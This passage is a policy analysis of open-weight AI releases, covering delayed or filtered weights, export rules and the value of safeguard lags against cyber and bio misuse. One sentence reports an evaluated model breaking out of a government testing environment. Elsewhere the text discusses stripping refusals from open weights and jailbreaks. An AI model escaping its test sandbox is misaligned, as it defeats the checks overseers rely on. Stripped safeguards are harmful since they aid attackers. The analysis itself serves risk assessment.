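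Small gains between open releases have also added up in general ability. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.6 scored less than two points above GLM-5.1, released 13 days earlier. But it scored more than nine points above DeepSeek's R1, from 2025, which is a larger difference than the average gap between the open and closed frontiers in early 2026.

A marginal test catches sudden jumps. If Z.ai's figure is right, GLM-5.3 scored over 20 points more than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, and a developer who applied OpenAI's second question to hacking could hardly have called such a release marginal. But once GLM-5.3's weights were public, any other developer could release an equally capable model and pass the test, so the least cautious developer sets the baseline for all the others, including those that take the test seriously.

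### Fixed baselines and shared limits

A fixed baseline shows the accumulated increase. Measured from the starting score of 40, the sixth release in the example adds 30 points instead of five. But a fixed baseline ignores later releases, so after one dangerous model became public, it would still forbid a second of equal ability, even if the second came from a more careful company and added almost nothing to the danger. Users would then lose the benefits of the newer model even though attackers could still use the old one.

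Another option is to limit the total. A ceiling of 60 would allow four of the six releases and stop the fifth. OpenAI's High threshold can serve as such a ceiling for its own open models, and gpt-oss stayed below it. But a ceiling that only one company observes does little when others can publish above it. To share a ceiling, developers would have to agree on the tests, the score and who checks the results. Kapoor and colleagues say their method can show that coordination is needed but can't bring it about.

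### When a rival will publish anyway

The remaining defence of an open release is that holding it back would change nothing. To see when this is true, let h be the extra harm to expect from each month that a capability is public, and D the number of months by which one developer's restraint delays it. Restraint then prevents harm of about

h × D.

If an equally capable model is already out, D is zero and the claim holds. If a rival is certain to publish in a month, D is one month. That delay has at least a little value, and more if defenders are in the middle of repairing their software.

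For this justification to hold, the rival's model also has to match the new one on the dangerous skill. Z.ai couldn't have pointed to Kimi K3 to argue that releasing GLM-5.3 changed nothing, because Kimi K3 was far behind GLM-5.3 on exploits. The rival's model should also be about as cheap and easy to run.

The claim becomes self-fulfilling when the rival's decision depends on one's own. Imagine five developers, each with a 30% chance of publishing a dangerous model. Each one works out the chance that at least one of the other four will publish:

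1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%.

If all five take this as a reason not to hold back, and each becomes 76% likely to publish, the chance that at least one of the other four will do so rises to

1 − 0.24⁴ ≈ 99.7%.

The prediction that all five made has come true, mainly because they all acted on it. It would have been right from the start if one of them had been determined to publish regardless of what the others did.

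Publishing a model can also speed up rivals. Other companies can build on the weights, as Anysphere did with Kimi K2.5, and learn from the methods. A developer that publishes because it expects a competitor's model soon may help that model arrive even sooner.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which situation applies. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) describes a media campaign in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, emphasised the battle against Chinese rivals as Meta released its open-weight model Muse Glimmer. Such competition may well be a real reason to publish, but Chinese developers could cite Meta's releases in the same way. Outsiders could test a developer's sincerity by asking it to promise publicly that it will withhold its models if named rivals withhold theirs. If those rivals are going to publish anyway, the developer gives up almost nothing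 by making the promise.

### Whether closed developers can use the same argument

OpenAI has reserved the right to apply this reasoning to the safeguards on its closed models. Its framework has a section headed "Marginal risk", and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism.

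An open-weight model seems to fit the description easily, since anyone can remove its refusals. The promise to stay more protective would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards a lot. If a rival's safeguards stop 20% of harmful requests and OpenAI's stop 90%, OpenAI could weaken its own until they stop only 25% and still keep that part of the promise. The condition about overall risk is stricter, but it is another marginal-risk judgement that OpenAI would make itself.

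There is a reasonable case for relaxing some safeguards once they no longer keep a capability from anyone, because refusals also hinder defenders such as Hugging Face's investigators. But some attackers keep using closed models even when an open-weight one would work, and safeguards can still hinder them.

OpenAI was still treating its new models as High in biology in August 2026. That is weak evidence about the clause, because the strongest closed models remain ahead of open-weight ones. A better test would be how OpenAI treats an older model such as GPT-5, which open-weight models have since overtaken in general ability.

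## When developers have withheld or changed open weights

A developer that thinks a model is too dangerous to publish as it stands can delay publication, remove the dangerous ability first, or withhold the weights. Developers of open-weight models did all three in 2026, though not always for safety reasons.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| April | Meta's Muse Spark | launched without weights |
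| July | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | weights published after a critical government test |
| August 28 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | weights published after a two-week delay |
| October 15 | Meta's Muse Spark Open | open version published six months after the closed one |
| October | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | hacking material removed from training, weights planned by November 4 |
| November 4 | Tencent's Hy4 | hacking material left out of training, weights to follow |
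| November 16 | Alibaba's Qwen4-Max | launched without weights, smaller open models promised |

### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, it said it would release the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as its reason for such a delay. A year earlier, in July 2025, OpenAI had postponed its own open model indefinitely to run more safety tests, according to TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, the following month.

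Ding and Anderson, who surveyed Chinese developers' precautions in November, report that Z.ai gave selected partners early access to the model, reviewed its security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. Z.ai described several layers of protection: software that screens risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. It also announced an "Open Source Shield" programme to audit selected open-source projects.

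Much of this stopped mattering to attackers on August 28, as Z.ai had in effect acknowledged when it said it would have no control over what people did with the published model. Z.ai had also said that only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. That restriction seems to have been pointless once anyone could download the model, unless the published version lacked those functions, and there is no sign that it did. The warnings were probably the most useful measure, because any flaws that owners fixed would stay fixed after the model was published.

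Safety may also account for less than the full two weeks. Moonshot allowed 11 days between launching Kimi K3 and its deadline for releasing the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gave a purely technical reason, which was that the company was still working out details with hosting partners and open-source programmers. GLM-5.3 should have needed less preparation because it has the same architecture as its predecessor, but some delay would have been normal anyway.

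Z.ai also had commercial reasons to wait. For two weeks, anyone who wanted the model had to use Z.ai's services. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company published the model's hacking scores while it held back the weights, so the safety delay also advertised the model's abilities. These commercial benefits were small, and a company interested only in sales could have waited longer. A bigger weakness of the delay is that Z.ai set the release date before it had finished the assessments, and it doesn't seem to have said what result would have changed its mind. On August 17 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the launch page and warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Z.ai published the weights 11 days later.

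### Kimi K3 and the government test

Moonshot had a clearer warning on July 23, four days before its deadline for publishing Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting exploits and attacks. They also concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. According to Ding and Anderson, the model also broke out of a UK AISI testing environment, but did not try to breach other companies' websites.

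TechInformed reports that Moonshot then published the weights. Forkast (2026) had objected that the company was in effect handing over a tool that people could strip of its remaining guardrails and run offline.

Moonshot could also cite the test in its defence, because Kimi K3 performed well behind the best closed models and completed no exploits on the main benchmark. Postponing the release to improve the model's refusals would have achieved little, since anyone with the weights could remove those refusals. If there was a good reason to wait, it was the model's ability to attack weak networks, which a few more weeks of safety training wouldn't have changed. The defenders of those networks might have used the time to improve their security, though small organisations with poor security are the least likely to do so.

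Moonshot had strong commercial reasons to publish Kimi K3's weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that open weights could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's computers and help it compete with American companies. thezvi's *On Kimi K3* cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had told investors it planned to list in Hong Kong within six months. The licence includes terms that protect Moonshot's revenue but do not address misuse. Companies above certain thresholds need a separate agreement to sell access to the model, or must display Moonshot's branding. Organisations that use the model internally are exempt from both.

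### Taking hacking out of the training

Three months later Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company had found hacking material in the text used for mid-training, which comes between the first long stage of training and the final one, and in the practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed this material from both and kept the general programming material.

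The company also trained a similar version without these precautions. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, the unfiltered version scored 90.5% and the filtered one 81.0%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The filtered model failed about twice as often, but its score was still nearly nine tenths of the unfiltered version's and higher than the previous Kimi model's.

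An attacker who can try again may hardly notice the difference. If failures were purely a matter of chance, the filtered model would succeed at least once in two attempts with probability

1 − 0.19² ≈ 96%,

which is better than one attempt with the unfiltered model. In reality some tasks are probably beyond the filtered model however often it tries, so 96% is too high. The loss also matters more in a long attack, where a failed step can alert the defenders.

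Moonshot says it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This could be a weak promise, because if the absolute frontier includes closed models such as Mythos 5, an open-weight model could be far better at hacking than any other open-weight model and still comply. On that reading, GLM-5.3 would have complied, because by Z.ai's own figures it trails Mythos 5 at writing exploits.

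Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent says it removed more from Hy4's training data, limiting security training to defensive work such as finding flaws and helping to fix them. It left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing systems for weaknesses. Tencent's own specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping people break into software, and judged that it could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier.

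This division between attack and defence is partly artificial, because attackers also need to find a flaw before they can exploit it. But open-weight models were already good at finding flaws, and were further behind closed models at writing exploits. If a developer can leave out only one of these abilities, exploit writing is the better one to leave out.

Nobody outside the two companies seems to have published a test of whether the removed abilities are gone. Once the weights are available, outsiders can measure what each model can do and how much training it takes to restore what was removed. They can't repeat Moonshot's comparison unless Moonshot shares the unfiltered version. Tencent has published no such comparison for Hy4, though it plans to release a report on its safety tests with the weights.

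A group with enough computing power might be able to restore the skill fairly easily. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 much of its hacking ability by further training an existing model on tasks that a program can check, and someone could do the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's precautions apply to the later stages of training, so the model may also have kept much of the security knowledge it learned in the first stage. Further training would be expensive, however, because the model has about three trillion parameters. Xiaojian Li of the AI safety company Fangcun AI told Ding and Anderson that leaving out offensive hacking material balances cost and effectiveness well but is "not perfect".

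Filtering out hacking material may do little harm to a model's programming ability. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) reproduces test results from Alibaba in which Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 75.5 on a programming benchmark and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 74.2. Nobody has verified these figures independently, and Alibaba may not be a neutral judge, since TechTarget reports that it has backed Moonshot. If a developer can filter out hacking material and still sell one of the best programming models, commercial pressure is less of an obstacle to filtering than to keeping weights private.

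### Models kept closed

Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max on November 16 without releasing the weights. According to Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, the company also introduced stronger security measures after incidents that had raised concern about open-weight models. Ding and Anderson list the unreleased weights among the signs that Chinese developers are holding back hacking abilities.

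However, Alibaba had kept its largest models closed for over a year. The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date* described a flagship that customers could use only through Alibaba's services. In April 2026, Jordamøn wrote in *The open-source runway* that every frontier release since Qwen3-Max had stayed closed, and connected the change to Alibaba's goal of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years. Free models attract developers, who may then rent Alibaba's computers, while Alibaba keeps its best models for paying customers. Safety may have become an additional reason by November, but it can't explain a policy that began in September 2025.

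Alibaba still promises smaller open-weight Qwen4 models but has not given their sizes or a release date. Whether keeping the flagship closed limits misuse will depend on what the smaller models can do. If Alibaba trains them on the flagship's answers, they could gain some of its skill at hacking as well as programming.

Meta also moved towards closed models for business reasons. It had built its reputation in AI on Llama, an open-weight family that fell behind competitors, and in April it launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights. Axios had reported that Meta planned open versions of its next models, and on October 15 it published Muse Spark Open. AFP's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reports that Meta had announced two newer closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, three days earlier. Meta therefore released the open model only when it had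 better closed ones to sell. This is in tension with Mark Zuckerberg's argument that a few companies should not control advanced AI, which CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* mentions.

The six months could also have helped with safety. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), Meta gave the open version extra safety training because people can modify it, and said the open version met release criteria based on its scaling framework. Extra safety training is a weak precaution, because people have easily undone such training in other models. The timing may have done more to limit the added risk, because Chinese companies had already published models that Meta treats as rivals of Muse Spark Open.

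### China's draft export rules

On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and altering malicious software, and restrict exports of tools that use AI to find flaws. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said non-state groups could use such technology against critical infrastructure and defence industries, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

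The proposal can hardly have caused Moonshot's filtering, although Ding and Anderson connect it to the restraint that followed. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro about a week after the draft appeared, and nobody can filter the data for a model of that size, train it and test it in a week. Tencent announced Hy4 less than three weeks after the draft. Both companies must have started earlier, perhaps because they expected rules, had heard about these ones, or were worried themselves. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, would be enough to do real harm. The draft may have had more effect on how the companies presented their decisions.

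Some of the criteria are better suited to protecting valuable technology than to preventing hacking. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict core technology for models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least two trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance. "Important data" is a legal category for information that could endanger national security or public safety if leaked. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is above the size threshold. GLM-5.3 is far better than Kimi K3 at writing exploits but is well below the threshold, so it could be covered only by its ranking.

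There are also signs of a strategic motive. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that in recent years China has used this list mostly for technologies it dominates, such as rare-earth processing, which give it leverage over other countries. Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards hacking abilities as strategic assets. A government can want to reserve such abilities for itself as well as keep them from criminals.

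The effect on open weights is uncertain because the draft makes generous exceptions for them. Technology that is already public falls outside the controls, and exports that involve open-source development would receive automatic licences once the company registers. The government would therefore learn of a release in advance but would not normally stop it. It is less clear whether the ban or the exceptions would take priority for an open-weight model that can also write malicious software. If the ban does, Z.ai might be unable to publish a successor to GLM-5.3 with the same skills. Otherwise, the ban would mainly affect specialised tools. Registration became compulsory immediately, but The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* reports that the public consultation ends on November 15, with final rules to follow.

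### American policy

The United States leaves open models largely to their developers. The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House framework provides for reviewing certain closed frontier models for hacking risk but reportedly does not cover open-source ones so far. Early review is more urgent for open-weight models, because a late review can still lead to repairs in a closed model but is of little use for an open-weight one.

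Although the framework leaves out open models, CAISI has tested GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and it examined Kimi K3 before the weights were public. But there is no agreement that developers will wait for the results and respond to them.

Export controls would be compulsory, but they have limited reach. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help after developers have lost control of published weights, but only if governments apply them at the right points. As an example of the government's power over closed models, he cites a June 12 order in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers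 worldwide. Nobody could carry out such an order for an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3.

A licence requirement could stop an American company from publishing weights. It would do little to stop Z.ai or Moonshot from publishing in China, where most of the strongest open-weight models come from. The United States could make it harder for these companies to obtain chips, which might delay their next models, or bar American cloud providers from hosting their models, which would inconvenience ordinary customers. Neither measure would affect copies people had already downloaded.

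### The July letter and Amodei's reply

In the July letter supporting open weights, more than 70 companies conceded that such models carry "real and distinct risks" but opposed banning the models in response. According to CBS News, they argued that open models strengthen defence, make AI more transparent, and let people find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei replied that he thought open weights were at least as likely to hinder safeguards as to help them.

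On safeguards, the evidence mostly supports Amodei. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which means that someone has edited out their refusals. Researchers need access to weights to study better protections, as the experiments with filtered training data show, but a developer can give them access without publishing a dangerous model.

The companies have a stronger argument when they say that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, as Hugging Face did after the July break-in. This is also an objection to filtering, because a model trained without offensive material might be worse at recognising an attack or proving that a suspected flaw is real. Moonshot says that open weights help organisations inspect older software that gets little attention, and they would benefit from a model that is better at finding flaws.

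The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a developer can remove the skills attackers need and leave those defenders need. Tencent says it has tried to do this. Outside testers could compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one on two sets of tasks, such as repairing flaws and writing exploits. If filtering lowers both scores equally, developers face the choice the letter's signatories describe. If it lowers only the exploit score, they could publish models useful to defenders with much less risk. Moonshot's single score combines finding flaws with exploiting them, so it can't be used to measure the effects separately.

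### What one unrestrained developer changes

By mid-November, it had become common for leading Chinese developers to hold something back, but each decided separately what to do. Z.ai delayed a model but did not remove its hacking capabilities. Moonshot and Tencent filtered different material, and Alibaba continued a commercial policy. The companies have no common threshold, no outside body checks their claims, and a company faces no penalty for changing its mind. China's final rules could fill some of these gaps, and its top economic planning agency said in November that it was speeding up new safety standards.

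The weakness of separate decisions is that attackers need only one model. If T₁ to Tₙ are the dates on which n developers publish weights with a certain capability, it becomes available on the earliest of them:

O = min(T₁, …, Tₙ).

Suppose five developers could publish open weights for a comparable model four, five, six, seven and nine months after the first closed one. The lag is four months if the fastest developer publishes, whatever the others do, and nine months if only the slowest does. Restraint is therefore most valuable among the leaders, and a single company that publishes anyway does less damage if it is far behind.

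Not all the leading open-weight developers have limited their models' hacking abilities. Attackers can already use GLM-5.3 to write exploits, so filtering Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4 can only help to prevent further advances. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found more flaws than any other model in one recent test, and attackers have used DeepSeek's models in large campaigns, yet Ding and Anderson don't include DeepSeek among the companies they describe as reducing offensive abilities. If DeepSeek or Z.ai publishes a stronger hacking model, Moonshot's stated principle would allow Moonshot to match it, because matching a model that is already public doesn't extend the frontier.

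## What a lag of a few months is worth

Safeguards that keep a capability from attackers for four to eight months could prevent a great deal of harm or hardly any. The amount depends on how many people attempt serious harm, how many of them the safeguards stop, how much less help those people get from the best open-weight model, and what defenders do in the meantime.

### A simple model

Suppose people make A serious attempts a month at some kind of harm and would all like to use a closed model. Safeguards stop a share s of them, who fall back on the best open-weight model. An attempt with the closed model causes x more damage, on average, than the same attempt with the open one. Over a lag of L months, the safeguards avoid harm of

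A × s × x × L.

Once an open-weight model catches up, x falls to zero and this sum stops growing. Defenders may still be better off afterwards because of work they did during the lag. Let f be the share of the extra damage that this work prevents, and H the number of months for which the advantage lasts. The total harm avoided is then

V = A × x × (s × L + f × H).

It is easy to overestimate f, because defenders would have used the same closed model to repair their systems even if it had no safeguards, though attackers would already have been using it too. So f covers only the extra protection defenders gain by working before the attacks start.

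*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed risk model. It multiplies the number of attempts by the probability of success and the damage from a success, then subtracts the risk that would exist with no AI assistant. It treats safeguards as adding to the time an attempt takes. For example, a novice might have a certain chance of success after ten weeks' work with an unrestricted model. If getting round the safeguards takes another five weeks, the novice needs 15 weeks to reach the same chance, and anyone who would give up after 12 weeks never reaches it. Safeguards can therefore stop people even if every safeguard can eventually be beaten.

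In the simple model above, a closed model is compared with the best open-weight model rather than with a world without AI. Comparing with a world without AI makes sense for a developer judging its own model, but it would make a closed model look dangerous even if anyone could download an equally good one.

Clymer and colleagues also simulated what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly appears. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the developer's limit, because novices needed time to use the jailbreak. An open-weight model that catches up is much like a jailbreak that nobody can fix. For harms that require long projects, the damage may therefore come some months after the weights are released.

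### Which assumption matters most

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are ten serious misuse attempts a month, safeguards stop half of them, and the closed model would add $2 million of damage to each. The safeguards prevent $40 million of damage if the lag is four months and $80 million if it is eight. Suppose also that each month of lag lets defenders prevent another 2.5% of the extra damage for two years afterwards. That prevents a further $48 million of damage with the four-month lag and $96 million with the eight-month lag.

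| Illustrative assumptions | Harm avoided, 4-month lag | Harm avoided, 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | $88 million | $176 million |
| Defenders gain nothing from the time | $40 million | $80 million |
| Safeguards stop 10% of attempts and defenders gain a fifth as much | $17.6 million | $35.2 million |
| The closed model adds only $0.2 million of damage per attempt | $8.8 million | $17.6 million |

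Doubling the lag doubles the result, but a realistic change in x can make the result ten times smaller. The four hacking groups that CrowdStrike described relied on older models and well-known weaknesses, so x was probably close to zero for them. For someone who wanted new browser exploits, x was large until GLM-5.3 came out.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publishing dangerous research mainly helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Safeguards on closed models presumably hinder the same people most, because a complete beginner can't do much with the model's answers and a leading expert may not need them.

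The number of attempts is just as important, and no good estimate of it exists for any of these harms. Measurements of the lag are now fairly precise, but making them more precise would do little to help estimate what safeguards are worth without better evidence on whom the safeguards stop.

### The lag as a difference in ability

How large x is depends partly on how fast closed models are improving. If the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every d months, a lag of L months leaves open-weight models at tasks shorter by a factor of

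2^(L/d).

If the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long they take an expert, doubles every 4.7 months, the best closed model can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as an open-weight model that lags by four months, and about 2.8 times as long as one that lags by seven. When the best closed model can complete a 20-hour task, the best open-weight model can therefore complete one of about seven to 11 hours. If the doubling time were eight months, the closed model's tasks would be only 1.4 to 1.8 times as long. A short lag can therefore mean a large difference in ability when progress is fast.

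Safeguards protect people only from attacks that fall within that difference. In the example, they hold back an attack that needs 15 hours of expert work but do little to stop one that needs five. The calculation also assumes steady progress, but Claude Mythos Preview was a sudden jump. Open-weight models caught up with its exploit writing sooner than with its reliability in long attacks.

### Time to adapt

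The main argument for temporary safeguards is that people can use the time to prepare. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls this time an "adaptation buffer", which begins when experts can clearly forecast that a dangerous capability is coming and ends when the capability is widely available. The buffer can be longer than the lag because preparation can start before any closed model has the capability. According to Toner, better forecasts and delayed open releases could both lengthen it.

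Much of the work Toner suggests doesn't require advanced AI. Governments could help operators of power grids and other critical systems improve their security, and could plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. In biology, they could screen orders for DNA, stockpile protective equipment and build up the ability to make vaccines quickly. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers these as examples of the scale of effort needed.

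AISI means the same thing when it calls the lag "preparation time", and it points to advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in basic security and AI-enhanced defences. According to Time's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking*, a 2024 Epoch AI report similarly described the lag as a window in which policymakers and AI companies could assess new capabilities.

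This kind of preparation reduces harm without restricting anyone's access to the model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. In the simple model, adaptation lowers x and leaves s unchanged.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why such buffers keep ending and new ones keep starting. Better chips and methods make it cheaper to train a model to any given standard. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a well-known test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As costs fall, more people can afford what was previously the best performance (the access effect), and the biggest spenders can achieve something better (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore tend to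 discover dangerous capabilities first, and everyone else follows after what the paper calls a "critical period".

In the basic version of their model, each developer has access only to the AI systems it can afford to train. Publishing weights removes that cost for everyone else, so the critical period ends on the day of release, long before most people could have trained such a system.

The strength of the adaptation argument depends on how well people use the time. By late May, maintainers had fixed only about one in seven of the serious flaws reported to them from Mythos Preview's search. Lambert thinks people are good at coping with such problems once they arrive. He sees reports of overstretched incident responders in October as a sign that the system is working. If he is right, defenders would have adapted quickly even without a head start, and f is small.

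Toner also accepts that a buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive at once. She mentions that new techniques could suddenly make already public models much better at hacking. The buffer would then end without any new release to warn defenders. In Iozzo's experiment, better agent software closed most of the gap in analysing one flaw, which shows on a small scale how this could happen.

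### If the capability spreads anyway

The security commentators Tom Uren and James Wilson think nobody can now restrict AI hacking ability to well-meaning users, whatever export controls apply to the best closed models. They say so in Risky Business' *Open weight models make the Mythos debate moot* (2026), where they discuss a warning from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation in which the open-weight model Kimi 2.5 was competitive with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured hacking tasks. Kimi 2.5 was released in late January, one to two months after those two models.

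This argument is strong for ordinary attacks, where an attacker loses little by using an older or weaker model, but it is weaker for the most dangerous skills. In the evaluation, Kimi 2.5 was also worse at discovering and exploiting flaws, the skills an attacker needs against a well-defended target.

Even a temporary safeguard can be worth having. With the starting values above, a safeguard that lasts one month avoids $10 million of harm in that time. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ignore the claim that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If every closed developer dropped its safeguards because an open-weight model would catch up in four months, attackers would get each new capability four months sooner.

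The objection does show how fragile some policies are. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 465* that most ideas about AI policy and safety assume a small number of companies where someone can intervene, for example through classifiers or identity checks. He thinks models like Kimi K3 completely change this. A law that requires such checks may be useful now, but it also needs a backup that still works when the capability is free to download.

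### The cost to defenders

Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that closed access would concentrate the best capabilities in a few well-resourced organisations, while open models give other defenders tools comparable to those attackers can use. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that security researchers complain that the guardrails on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 block cybersecurity questions even when the purpose is defence.

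If refusals slow defenders down enough, f becomes negative. In the four-month example, safeguards do more harm than good if they leave the extra damage more than 8.3% higher for the following two years. A small company that can't get its own code checked could see an increase that large. An honest defender may accept a refusal that an attacker could get around by lying about their purpose or trying several accounts.

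However, when a closed model refuses to help a defender, the defender can use the same open-weight model as the attacker, as Hugging Face did. Refusals therefore also hinder defenders most when open-weight models are far behind. Closed developers can reduce this problem by giving defenders a less restricted version, as Anthropic did when it gave its partners Mythos Preview. This works well for large companies that are easy to vet, but Hugging Face's complaint about concentration still applies to everyone outside such programmes.

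### Controlling the weights

If one successful attack could kill millions of people, delaying attackers' access to dangerous models by a few months may seem inadequate compared with preventing it altogether. Toner wrote her essay in response to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that aims at prevention. They want governments to track advanced chips, and developers to protect weights from theft and build safeguards into their models.

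Toner agrees that terrorists might use advanced AI to cause catastrophic harm, and that the world isn't ready for it. She objects that the proposal targets a fixed level of capability. Watching the few companies able to train the very best models is feasible. But the ability to help a novice make a known virus stays just as dangerous as the computing power it requires falls, perhaps from a world-class cluster to a gaming chip in a couple of years. She compares this to a world in which bombs need less and less uranium, until governments have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium.

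Nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Published model weights have no such bottleneck. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear controls still required international inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

Anthropic, which has warned most loudly about open weights, isn't asking for a ban. *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. According to The Indian Express, Amodei wants the government to keep powerful chips from authoritarian countries, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two measures would lengthen the lag. Compulsory tests could do more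 if developers had to withhold models that failed, but they would work only in countries that enforced them.

Pilz and colleagues also want governments to prepare for exceptions, where a capability gives attackers a large and lasting advantage. In those cases, defenders may be unable to keep up even with better models, and governments may have to limit the capability's spread from the start. The case for strict control is therefore strongest where adaptation takes much longer than any likely lag.

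### Why software and viruses differ

Suppose defenders need T months to adapt to a new capability and start when the first closed model has it. When an open-weight model catches up after L months, they are still exposed for another

T − L

months, or not at all if L is larger. Shevlane and Dafoe explain why T varies so much. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, and users' computers may install it automatically. A website's owner can fix the site for every visitor at once. By contrast, there is still no vaccine against HIV, despite decades of research.

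Physical systems can also take a long time to repair. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system.

| What defenders must do | Time needed | Exposed after a 4-month lag | Exposed after an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch software at half of organisations | 57 to 133 days | up to 11 days | none |
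| Replace old equipment | 2 years (invented) | 20 months | 16 months |
| Develop and stockpile medical defences | 3 years (invented) | 32 months | 28 months |

The first row uses the rough estimates of patching time from the Mythos Preview case. It makes the defenders' position look better than it is, because half of organisations would still be unpatched by then. Even so, a lag of a few months is about as long as it takes to fix a particular piece of software, and an extra month or two can make the difference in whether most users have the fix in time.

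Amodei, quoted by The Indian Express, worries that capable models may be able to turn viruses into pandemic weapons quickly, while defence is "a multi-year operational task in the best case". If defence took three years, a four-month lag would cover only a ninth of that time. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very good protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Having the better model doesn't guarantee an advantage if attacking is much easier than defending.

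A short delay can be valuable in biology because the possible damage is so large. Suppose, for illustration, that making a capability public adds 0.3 percentage points a year to the chance of an engineered pandemic that would kill ten million people. Safeguards that hold for four months then prevent an expected 10,000 deaths, even if nobody uses the time to prepare. For software, more of the benefit comes from defenders fixing vulnerabilities before the weights are public.

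Some biological defences, such as better DNA screening, also take much less time than a vaccine. Work on the slowest defences, such as vaccine factories and stockpiles, has to begin well before a closed model has the dangerous capability. Toner's broader definition of the buffer is most useful for these slow defences. In 2025, she thought forecasts were already clear enough to start preparing for models that help novices make known pathogens.

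### After an open-weight model catches up

Safeguards can still prevent some harm after the lag ends, because many attackers keep using Claude. Suppose 30% of the attackers in the example never consider an open-weight model, safeguards stop half of them, and each one stopped does $2 million less damage. The safeguards then avoid $3 million of harm a month, or $36 million a year, which is almost as much as they avoid during the four-month lag. This benefit shrinks if attackers learn to switch to open-weight models.

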